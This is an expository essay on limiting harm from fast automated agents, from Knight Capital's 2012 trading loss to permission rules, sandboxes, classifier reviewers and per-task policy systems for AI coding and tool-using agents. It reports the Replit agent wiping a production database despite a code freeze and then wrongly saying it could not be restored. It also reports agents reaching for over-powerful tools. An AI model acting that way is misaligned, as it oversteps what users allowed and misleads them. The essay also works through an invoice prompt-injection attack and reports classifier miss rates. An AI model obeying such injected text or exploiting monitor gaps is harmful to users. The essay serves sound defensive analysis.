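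A limit that spans several exchanges is harder to enforce. A broker may divide a customer's $1m credit limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but it may not move the unused part from one exchange to another. The broker would therefore refuse a customer who wanted to place $300,000 of orders on one exchange, even if the customer had no orders elsewhere. The same problem arises for an agent with one budget and accounts at several shops, unless a single program approves every purchase.

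### Why the rule did not prevent the loss

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the accident. Knight had several limits, but none could stop the router. Its checks for mistaken orders ran before orders reached the router, where the fault was. A limit on prices did not cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight had also set a $2m limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but no software enforced it. Staff were supposed to watch the account on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

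Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check would rarely block anything useful, because there is no reason for a router to buy more shares than the customer ordered. A similar check on the traveller's agent would stop it from holding six seats for one passenger.

The accident is evidence against the theory that liability makes firms careful. Knight bore most of the loss itself, so it had a strong financial reason to prevent it, and the precaution would have been cheap. The SEC found that a simple second check of the servers could have averted it. But a firm will not spend money on a risk it has not noticed, however large the potential loss, and Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. They mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that those worked. In October 2011 another Knight system had mistakenly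 used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5m, and Knight fixed that fault without asking what else could send mistaken orders.

A regulator can help by telling firms which risks to look for, as the Market Access Rule did by naming mistaken and duplicate orders. But the SEC relied on each broker to judge its own controls and on the broker's chief executive to certify them once a year. In its 2012 certificate, Knight stated only that it had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that nobody noticed. Although the rule required limits that act in advance, the SEC did not penalize Knight for lacking them until 14 months after the accident. It was the first case enforcing the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

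### The arithmetic of speed

The loss that a faulty program causes before someone stops it can be written as

*L* = *r* × *d* × *t*

where *r* is the number of actions per second, *d* is the average loss per action and *t* is the number of seconds people need to detect the fault and stop the program. Knight's router made 4 million trades in 2,700 seconds, or about 1,480 a second, at an average loss of $115 each. That comes to $460m in total, $170,000 a second or roughly $10m a minute.

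The average loss per trade was less than the $150 that the traveller allowed her agent to spend on a new flight. A limit on the size of each action would therefore have done little for Knight, which lost so much because it made so many trades. The formula is approximate because it treats *r* and *d* as constant. Knight's own orders moved prices against it, so later trades probably cost more than earlier ones. More orders also reached Power Peg after Knight removed the new code from the other servers.

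Liability is a weaker deterrent when an agent acts quickly, because the loss grows every second while the operator's ability to pay does not. The operator in the earlier example could pay at most $50,000 per incident. At Knight's rate of loss, it would owe that much after 0.3 seconds. It would pay nothing for further harm, so it would have no financial reason to cut its reaction time from an hour to ten minutes, even though doing so would save hosts about $500m.

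If software refuses every action that would take total exposure above a hard cap *C*, exposure cannot exceed *C*, however long people take to respond (*t*). Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5m a second, so they would have reached the $2m limit on its account in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2m would be $140,000.

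The cap works only if the software checks it before each order and counts orders that have not yet gone through. If it counted only confirmed trades, and confirmations arrived two seconds late, Knight's position would have overshot the limit by about $5m. A cap on positions also doesn't always cap losses. A buyer can lose only what he paid, but someone who sells shares he doesn't own can lose more than the sale price, because he has to buy them later and the price may have risen.

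A cap set too low stops legitimate business. A firm as large as Knight could not have traded at all under an overall limit of $2m. A $2m limit made sense for this account, which held positions only temporarily, and Knight had chosen the figure itself. Caps interfere least with legitimate business where a program's normal activity is well below the level that would do serious harm.

### Rate limits, caps, breakers, delays and reversals

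Caps are one of several ways to limit the damage from a fast program. They affect different parts of the formula.

| Limit | Effect on the loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Fewer actions per second | The loss keeps growing until someone stops the program |
| Spending cap | A fixed maximum | Useful actions also stop at the cap |
| Circuit breaker | An automatic stop after a warning sign | Some faults never produce the sign |
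| Delay | Time to cancel before an action takes effect | Urgent actions cannot wait |
| Reversal | Repair after the event | Somebody else may have to give up a gain |

With a rate limit of 10 trades a second, Knight would have lost about $3m in the same 45 minutes. Requiring a person to approve each step is an extreme form of rate limit, because they can approve only as many actions as they can read.

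A circuit breaker halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered, exchanges began to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too sharply. The SEC explained that year that the pause gives a stock time to attract new buyers and sellers and settle at a reasonable price. The law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, as saying that these breakers helped to limit the effect of Knight's accident. But they responded to each stock's price, not each firm's losses, so Knight could keep losing money in stocks whose prices had moved less. Similarly, a breaker that stops an agent after 20 deletions in a minute might not prevent a single deletion of something important.

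Delays suit payments better than trading. A bank could hold a transfer to a new recipient for an hour with little inconvenience, but a broker cannot hold a customer's order for that long while prices move. A delay also helps only if someone uses the time to catch the problem. Knight had 89 minutes between the first warning email and the opening of the market, but did not act on the warning.

Exchanges can also cancel trades that are "clearly erroneous". On the day of the flash crash, they decided to cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from normal. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010) records that traders did not understand how the exchanges chose this threshold, which added to the confusion, and that the exchanges then adopted more definite rules. As a result, Knight got little relief. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that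 the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. One was Wizzard Software, whose price had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* reports that the exchange cancelled only the Wizzard trades at $4.68 or above.

Knight asked the SEC for permission to undo more of its trades and did not get it. An Associated Press story in the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reports that its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, complained that this was an error "by any definition". But many of the other parties to those trades had done nothing wrong. Cancelling a trade would have moved Knight's loss to someone who had sold shares at a good price and perhaps already spent the money. Brokers who expected such relief would also have less reason to test their software.

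### Hosts without an exchange's powers

AI agents now trade shares. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers of the online broker Robinhood can choose agents that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models. The Market Access Rule still requires a broker to check any agent's order that goes to an exchange. But the rule's credit limits guard against losses that the customer cannot cover, so an agent could lose a customer's entire savings without exceeding them. In June 2026, Democratic members of a House committee asked the SEC to explain its view of agentic trading, which they said raised questions about brokers' duties and the accountability of AI developers (Law360, *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*).

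Many financial offences require proof that someone intended to deceive or knew what they were doing. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks what could replace that proof if an agent commits the offence and no person is behind it. The Market Access Rule partly avoids this problem because a broker breaks the rule by having inadequate controls, so the SEC did not need to show that anyone at Knight meant to send the orders.

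Most hosts outside finance lack the conditions that make such a rule workable. Every order on an exchange carries the identifier of a broker who is legally responsible for it. Requests to a website need not carry one, which is how Bidder's Edge got past eBay's blocks. The SEC can impose the same duty on every broker, while each host sets its own limits and sees only its own traffic. An agent that does $100 of damage at each of 10,000 sites causes $1m of harm without coming near any one site's cap. Only the agent's operator can add up the total, so the operator is the closest equivalent of the broker.

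The operator would still need something to add up. Software can calculate the size of an order in dollars before sending it by multiplying the price by the number of shares, but it cannot put a similar price on deleting a file or copying a password. It can count files, but ten files may be worthless or may hold a company's only customer records. Speed is also a poor guide to this kind of harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the company logged just over 17,000 events in five days, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, an average of one every 25 seconds. Most hosts also cannot cancel what an agent has done. A company can restore deleted files if it kept a backup, but it cannot recall a password that someone else has copied.

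## Coding agents: approval prompts, allowlists and sandboxes

A coding agent writes and runs commands on its user's computer, where one mistaken command can delete months of work. A spending cap cannot prevent this, so developers limit coding agents in other ways. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses written rules, approval prompts, an optional sandbox and a second AI model that reviews commands. OpenAI's Codex uses similar controls but relies more on the sandbox.

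### One command through the rules

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, test the result and share it with colleagues. After changing the code, Claude, the AI model inside the product, writes this line:

```
npm test && git push
```

The first half runs the project's tests. If they pass, the second half sends the new code to a shared server. Before either half runs, the Claude Code program compares the line with the developer's settings. In simplified form, they might read:

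```
allow:  Bash(npm test *)
        Edit(/src/**)
ask:    Bash(git push *)
deny:   Bash(rm *)
        Read(.env)
```

Bash is a program that runs typed commands, and the asterisk stands for any further text. An allow rule lets a matching action run without asking the user, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask first, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code splits the line at the `&&` and checks each half. The test command matches an allow rule, but the push command matches an ask rule, so Claude Code asks the developer before running either.

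Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a company denies every command that begins with `aws`, an employee cannot use an allow rule to permit `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. In a robots.txt file, the longest matching rule applies, so a site owner can let crawlers visit one page in a section that is otherwise closed to them. Anthropic's order is less flexible, but it prevents a forgotten allow rule from overriding a ban.

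File rules match by path. `Edit(/src/**)` covers everything in the project's `src` folder, and `Read(.env)` covers every file in the project named `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords. Claude Code interprets some patterns more broadly in a deny rule than in an allow rule. Allowing edits to `src/**` covers only the `src` folder at the top of the project, while denying access to `secrets/**` covers every folder called `secrets`, however deep. If a file is a link to another file, an allow rule applies only if it matches the paths of both, but a deny rule applies if it matches either.

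Claude Code applies these rules, not the model. Writing "never push" in Claude's instructions makes Claude less likely to try a push, but blocking one requires a rule. A command rule matches the text of a command, not its effects. A rule that allows `npm test` therefore allows whatever tests the project contains, including a badly written one that could delete a folder. For this reason, Anthropic recommends the sandbox to users who need a firm limit on file or network access.

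### When no rule matches

Suppose Claude next writes `python migrate.py`, to run a script that changes a database. None of the rules above covers it, so the outcome depends on the permission mode that the developer has chosen. Anthropic offers several:

| Mode | An action that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user, except about reading files and similar low-risk steps |
| Accept edits | File changes in the project go ahead, and Claude Code asks about most other commands |
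| Auto | A second AI model reviews most commands |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that Manual mode would ask about |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs |

Only "don't ask" mode comes close to a strict allowlist. It suits jobs that run overnight, when nobody is there to answer a question. The migration script would not run in this mode, even if the job needed it. In manual mode, a person can approve a useful action that the list's author did not foresee. Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses permissions.

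### Limits enforced by the operating system

Permission rules apply before a command starts, while a sandbox restricts the command as it runs. Programs open files and network connections through the operating system, which can refuse any request outside the sandbox's limits. Anthropic applies these limits to each command Claude runs in the sandbox and to every program the command starts.

By default, a sandboxed command can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read most files on the computer, although users can restrict this further. It can reach the network only through a proxy program, which runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination against a list of allowed domains that starts empty.

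These limits hold even when the model errs, because the check does not depend on the model's judgement. If a faulty test tries to delete the developer's photographs, the operating system blocks the deletion, whether Claude wrote the test by mistake, followed an injected instruction or ran a colleague's test. The permission rules would have let the same test start, because its command was only `npm test`.

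The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the October 2025 announcement of the sandbox, explains that without network limits, an agent influenced by an attacker could send out the keys that log the developer into other computers, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. For sessions that run on its own servers, Anthropic also keeps the real password for the shared code server outside the sandbox. A proxy attaches the password only after checking that a push is going to the approved branch of the code.

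A sandbox doesn't block harmful actions that stay inside its boundary. A command can still delete every file in the project folder. If the user has allowed a connection to the company's database, the sandbox lets through a command to erase the database as well as a search. Sandboxes can also fail and leave outsiders exposed to harm, as happened before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic has revised its designs after failures, some of which involved network routes that the design permitted. The company still argues for fixed limits on files, network and execution rather than relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

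### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, while Codex's is on by default, with network access off. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in the usual setup on a developer's own computer, Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but requests approval to change files elsewhere or use the network.

With these defaults, Codex would run the developer's tests without an approval prompt but would show one for the push, because pushing needs the network. Claude Code showed a prompt for the push because the developer had listed it. Codex would show one even if nobody had thought of pushes, so it depends less on the rule writer's foresight. But its prompt is less informative, because dangerous uploads and routine downloads both need the network.

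Codex has command rules too, with the decisions allow, prompt and forbidden. When several rules match, OpenAI applies the most restrictive, much as Anthropic does. An allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox. For its own staff, OpenAI permits expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. In Codex's cloud version, the system has access to passwords while it installs the software a project needs, and it removes them before the agent starts work.

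### How carefully people answer prompts

Narrow permissions produce many approval prompts because a coding agent's needs change from task to task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of an assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers store code. Summarising the open issues in one project takes two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A narrower token would fit this task but not the next, which might be to repair the code. One response is software that generates new permissions for each task, but the usual response has been to ask the user.

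Claude Code users accept nearly all of its approval prompts. The often-cited figure of 93% originally comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

A 97% approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. When Claude presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they do exercise judgement when asked about something larger than a single command.

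Anthropic tested attention to approval prompts by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an artificial environment. At one point in each session, the text of a prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it was harmless. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The model that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

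The model blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the model allowed. The other 110 got past both. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the model's would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own computers, which could explain why they did badly overall, but not why they got worse as a session went on. Anthropic, which paid for the study, has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells a product that is more useful when it runs without interruption.

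Frequent prompts also lead users to widen the allowlist. In the same 2026 post, Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Many users had written rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts without adding actions to the allowlist. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use, but that figure does not show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

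### A second model as the reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The mode first applies the user's rules, but ignores allow rules broad enough to let any program run. It then allows most reading and most edits inside the project folder, which developers can usually undo. Most other actions go to a *classifier*, a second AI model that decides whether to block them.

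In the version that Anthropic first described, the classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Leaving out the explanations prevents Claude from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and leaving out the contents keeps injected instructions away from it. The classifier works in two passes. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second reconsiders, with more reasoning, whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic published the error rates for both:

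| Test | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions allowed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out allowed, from 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass reduces mistaken blocks from 85 to four per 1,000 harmless actions, but the classifier also misses more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier missed a smaller share, 11%, in the experiment with testers, where the commands were clearly dangerous.

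In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a forced push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

#### Judging harm before it happens

The classifier is part of a permission system because it decides before an action runs, but it bases the decision on a judgement about harm. The developer's ask rule applied to every push, whereas the classifier's decision depends on what a particular push would do. By default it allows an ordinary push to the project's own repository and blocks one that would overwrite history or send passwords to a public site. The decision also depends on whether the action is reversible, whether it affects somebody else's property and whether the user consented. A court would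 consider much the same facts in deciding whether someone had taken reasonable care.

In Kaplow's terms, auto mode applies a standard in advance. It handles some of the unforeseen situations that make lists too strict or too loose, but it lacks the certainty of a list. For example, if a user tells Claude not to push, the classifier treats that as a reason to block a push, but the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

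The operator writes the standard that the classifier applies. Anthropic's first version listed more than 20 kinds of action to block, and users could edit the list. The company has since added many more. When the classifier refuses an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

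Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may use it for different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against those models with permissions bypassed, so there were very few successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

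OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex, which examines only the requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of what it sees. Claude Code's users approve a smaller share, so the reviewer's value depends on which 1% it refuses. OpenAI found that after more than half of the refusals in its internal use, Codex went on to find an acceptable solution.

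### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent, which builds software from users' descriptions, erased a live production database using access it was supposed to have. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the agent. He had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it.

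The agent had a valid connection to the database, so the failure was in authorisation rather than authentication. Lemkin had set a clear limit in conversation, but no software enforced it.

A narrower list could have blocked commands that delete or restructure data during the freeze, but only if it covered the command the agent ran. A rule requiring Lemkin's approval would have depended on him reading the prompt. He probably would have read it on the first day of a freeze, but perhaps not after approving 50 other commands.

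A separate production credential would have been more reliable. The agent would have worked on a copy of the database, with a password that opened only the copy, so the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. Nobody would have needed to predict which command might cause damage. This adds a step, since a person or another program has to transfer finished changes to the live system.

A backup does not prevent a deletion, but it limits the loss to recovery time and any data added since the last copy. Lemkin got his records back because Replit could restore the database to an earlier state, but he had to discover this himself after the agent wrongly ruled it out.

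Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. He said Replit was starting to separate development and production databases automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss a project without changing it.

### Who pays under the vendors' terms

Lemkin bore most of the loss, in lost time and disrupted work. A refund returns what a customer paid for the tool, which may bear little relation to the value of what the tool destroyed. Standard contracts likewise tie the company's liability to what the customer paid. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous six months. OpenAI's terms set the same minimum but counted twelve months of payments, and they excluded damages for lost data. Business customers sign separate contracts,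 which commonly tie the limit to the fees they pay. Some places do not let companies enforce such limits against consumers.

A developer who pays $100 a month and loses data worth $400,000 could therefore recover at most $600 under Anthropic's terms or $1,200 under OpenAI's. These limits weaken an operator's incentive to prevent harm, much as being too poor to pay would. If the five yearly losses in the earlier example all fell on customers with a $1,200 limit, the operator would owe $6,000 a year and would have no legal reason to spend $500,000 on a check that prevents 90% of them.

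Users should arguably bear some of the loss, because they know what their data is worth and can often back it up cheaply, while an operator that had to insure every customer's database would charge all of them for it. But users cannot redesign the agent or measure how often its classifier fails. The operator's main reason to improve the agent is the risk of losing customers. That risk led Replit to announce changes within days of a widely read complaint, but an operator would be under less pressure after a failure that got less publicity.

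These limits bind only people who accepted the terms. If an agent deletes a client's records from a shared server, the client has not agreed to the operator's terms and can sue the operator, the user or both in tort for the full loss.

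## Permissions computed for each task

A fixed list that suits one task is often too narrow or too broad for the next, so since 2025 researchers have built systems that write a new list of permissions for each request. The main purpose is to contain prompt injection, because an injected instruction does little damage if the list for the current task doesn't permit it.

Suppose the owner of a small business tells her agent, "Pay the invoice in my inbox." An attacker has added hidden instructions to the invoice to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and has replaced the supplier's account number with his own. The owner never asked for any email to be forwarded, so a list of allowed actions made for this task can exclude forwarding. The payment to the attacker is harder to stop, because she did ask the agent to pay the account on the invoice.

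### Progent: rules about tools and their arguments

An agent acts by calling tools, such as `send_payment`, and gives each call arguments, such as an account number and an amount. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call. At the start of a task, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes a policy. For the invoice, it might write:

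```
allow  search_emails  when subject matches "invoice"
allow  read_email     when folder = "inbox"
allow  send_payment   when account = *, amount = *
```

The asterisks stand for any value, since the request gives neither an account nor an amount. Progent then applies the policy to each call:

```
check(call):
    if a forbid rule for this tool matches:  block
    if an allow rule for this tool matches:  run
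    otherwise:                               block
```

No rule covers forwarding email, so Progent blocks that call and prompts the agent to continue with the user's task. The check doesn't use a language model, so the wording of the invoice cannot influence it.

The policy can change as the agent learns more. A model first decides whether an update might be necessary, without seeing what the last tool returned. If so, it drafts a new policy with the invoice in view, and at this point hidden text could mislead it. Progent therefore compares the two policies with a solver, a program that can prove logical statements. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

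*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that it allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. If the invoice persuaded the model to add a rule for forwarding email, the solver would catch it.

The false account number could pass this comparison. After reading the invoice, the model would probably replace the asterisks with the account and amount printed there. The new rule allows fewer payments than the old one, so Progent would adopt it without the owner's approval, even though the only account it permits is the attacker's. If the first policy had left out payments, adding them would require approval, but the owner would still have to notice that the account number was wrong.

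A fixed rule works better here. Progent lets a company write generic policies that apply to every task and override the computed one:

```
forbid send_payment  when not (account in approved_suppliers)
```

This stops the false number because somebody recorded the printer's real account beforehand, but it also blocks the first invoice from every new supplier. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

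### CaMeL: a fixed plan and labelled data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, settles the steps of a task before the agent reads any untrusted text. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of such systems, explain that it separates planning from data processing. An interpreter, a program that carries out the plan one step at a time, tracks where each value came from and checks policies when the plan calls a tool. A simplified plan for the invoice might be:

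```
email = find_email("invoice")               # origin: inbox
bill  = extract(email, [account, amount])   # origin: inbox
require  payment_policy(bill.account)
send_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The hidden text cannot add a forwarding step, because the plan comes from the owner's request alone. The interpreter also tracks that the account number came from an email. A strict payment policy could require account numbers to come from the owner or her supplier records.

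That policy would block both the false account number and the real one, because both would reach the agent by email. A value's origin shows who could have tampered with it but can't show whether anyone did. To pay Harbour Print, the owner would need to have its account number on file or approve the payment herself. CaMeL and Progent therefore both need information from outside the invoice to catch this attack. CaMeL is also harder to install. Shi and colleagues note that it requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools.

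### How many attacks the systems stop

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, gives an agent simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks and plants prompt injections in the text it reads. Researchers measure how often the agent carries out the attacker's task and how often it completes the user's.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent and to write policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many of the user's tasks with Progent as without it. The initial policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, as the agent, Progent reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%.

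The 1.0% figure is for the case where a careless user approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so that person made far fewer decisions than someone approving every call. This matters because people stop reading frequent prompts.

AgentDojo's standard attacks use fixed wording, whereas a real attacker can try again. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a second model rewrite each injection over six rounds, using only a count of how often each version had worked. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, another 2024 model, they found:

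| Defence | Rewritten attacks that succeeded | Fall in tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | – |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| Progent | 7.7% | At most 7 percentage points |
| DRIFT | 6.4% | 18 percentage points |

PIGuard and ProtectAI are filters that check incoming text for injected instructions. PIGuard had blocked every attack that used the fixed wording, but its score on that standard test was weak evidence of how it would perform against a persistent attacker. Like Progent, DRIFT limits the agent to calls derived from the user's request, but it also relies on a model to judge whether text conflicts with that request. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of their five models.

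Progent prevented about 85% of the successful attacks and lowered task completion by at most 7 points. These results are close to those of the narrow allowlist in the earlier worked example, which prevented 80% of the harm by blocking 5% of actions. The comparison is loose because a benchmark counts a stolen inbox and a small wrong payment as one attack each, even though the harm differs.

Newer models need these defences less often. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence, yet DRIFT still reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. A company that put a strict list on a resistant model would therefore complete far fewer tasks in order to prevent rare failures, which makes sense only if those failures would cause large losses.

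### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's requests by how much the agent must take from outside text. A request to change an address can specify the action and every detail. "Pay the invoice in my inbox" specifies the action, but the agent must get the account and amount from the invoice. With "Do everything on my to-do list", the agent must get even the actions from the list. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the action open, and at most 63.9% of the time when it named one. Filters do poorly on open requests because an injected instruction can look like another item on the list.

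Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request, but for many open requests they gave the agent only tools for reading. They therefore protect the owner partly by withholding tools the agent needs to do the work.

Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages. The owner's agent could first search the inbox, then look for a plan that fits its existing permissions, and ask for more permissions only if it finds none. If it found three unpaid invoices, it would ask the owner which one she meant. However, Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Sehwag and colleagues in which agents became much more vulnerable to injections while seeking clarification.

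### Showing an agent what access costs

A list of permitted calls does not affect which of them the agent chooses. If the policy lets the agent pay an invoice through either a payment form or an administrator's console, the agent might use the console, where a mistake could do far more damage.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice in 544 simulated tasks. Any of six tools could complete each task, but three were more powerful than necessary. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the ordinary personnel system or overwrite the company database. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all three ordinary ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in fewer than 10%, but errors made even GPT-5.2 more likely to choose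 a powerful tool. It chose one at the outset in five tasks, and in 35 tasks it chose one after two ordinary tools had failed.

#### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents for access, in a scheme they call elastic least privilege. The agent has a small baseline of free access and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. It pays from a budget that refills over time. Ignoring a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

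cost = *s* × (sum of the weights of everything borrowed)

In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The multiplier *s* depends on how many of three properties the session has: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send or change things outside. It is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. Combining all three is forbidden, so the agent can never acquire the third.

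The agent sees these charges before it acts, so it can compare plans. Suppose it has to repair a public software project whose bug reports come from strangers. Read access to the code uses 1.5 units of its budget a minute, while read and write access uses 12. Reading for six minutes and then both reading and writing for six more uses 93 units, including the surcharge for asking again. Borrowing both kinds of access for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. Separate software issues the credentials and withdraws them when the loan expires or the budget runs out, so those limits hold even if the agent ignores the charges.

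Forbidding this combination would stop the agent from paying the owner's invoice, because her inbox contains both untrusted text and sensitive data, and a payment has an external effect. Closing the inbox first would not help, because the session keeps these properties as long as the agent retains what it has read. The owner would have to approve the payment as an exception, or trusted software would have to pass only checked details to a new session. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their scheme obstructs some legitimate work in this way.

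#### Whether agents respond to the costs

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the 544 tasks with eight models. They labelled each tool as read, write or administer and gave it a score from 1 to 10. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave response times instead had no such effect, so the models were responding to the information about access.

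On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The agent tried each ordinary tool once and then turned to a powerful one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to use the least access necessary helped more. The model that improved most went from completing 18.8% of tasks without a powerful tool to completing 51.1%. In the remaining tasks, it either used a powerful tool or did not finish.

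The experiment tested only what agents do with the information. It did not include a budget that could run out, so it does not show how much useful work such a limit would stop.

### Authorising effects instead of calls

A tool's name can be a poor guide to what it does. For example, permission to send email covers both sending a thank-you note and leaking a customer list. In *Access Control for Agentic AI: From Permissions to Effects*, Wei and Xiong (2026) propose that the owner authorise effects instead of tools. They define an effect as an action on a resource, with recipients and an amount where these apply. Before the agent starts, the owner's request becomes a grant, which lists the effects the agent may cause.

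Each service publishes an *effect contract*, a signed description of everything a particular call might do, including its effects on third parties. The agent may make the call only if the grant covers every effect in the contract. For the invoice, the two might read:

```
grant for this task
    read      the Harbour Print invoice
    spend     up to $500, paid to Harbour Print

contract for send_payment(account, amount)
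    spend     the amount, paid to the account's holder
    disclose  the payer's name to the account's holder
```

A payment to the false account number fails this test if the bank can tell who holds the account, because the grant covers only payments to Harbour Print. The genuine payment also fails, because nobody thought to authorise disclosing the payer's name. More accurate contracts can therefore cause more false refusals until people learn to write fuller grants.

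Wei and Xiong also separate the sources an agent reads by what each may be used to decide. A supplier directory can count as evidence and be used to establish which account belongs to Harbour Print. The invoice is only data, so it can influence what the agent attempts but cannot add to the grant. An agent with a loose grant can still be manipulated. If the owner had authorised a payment to any supplier, the invoice could lead the agent to pay the wrong one.

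#### A list of consequences and a test of harm

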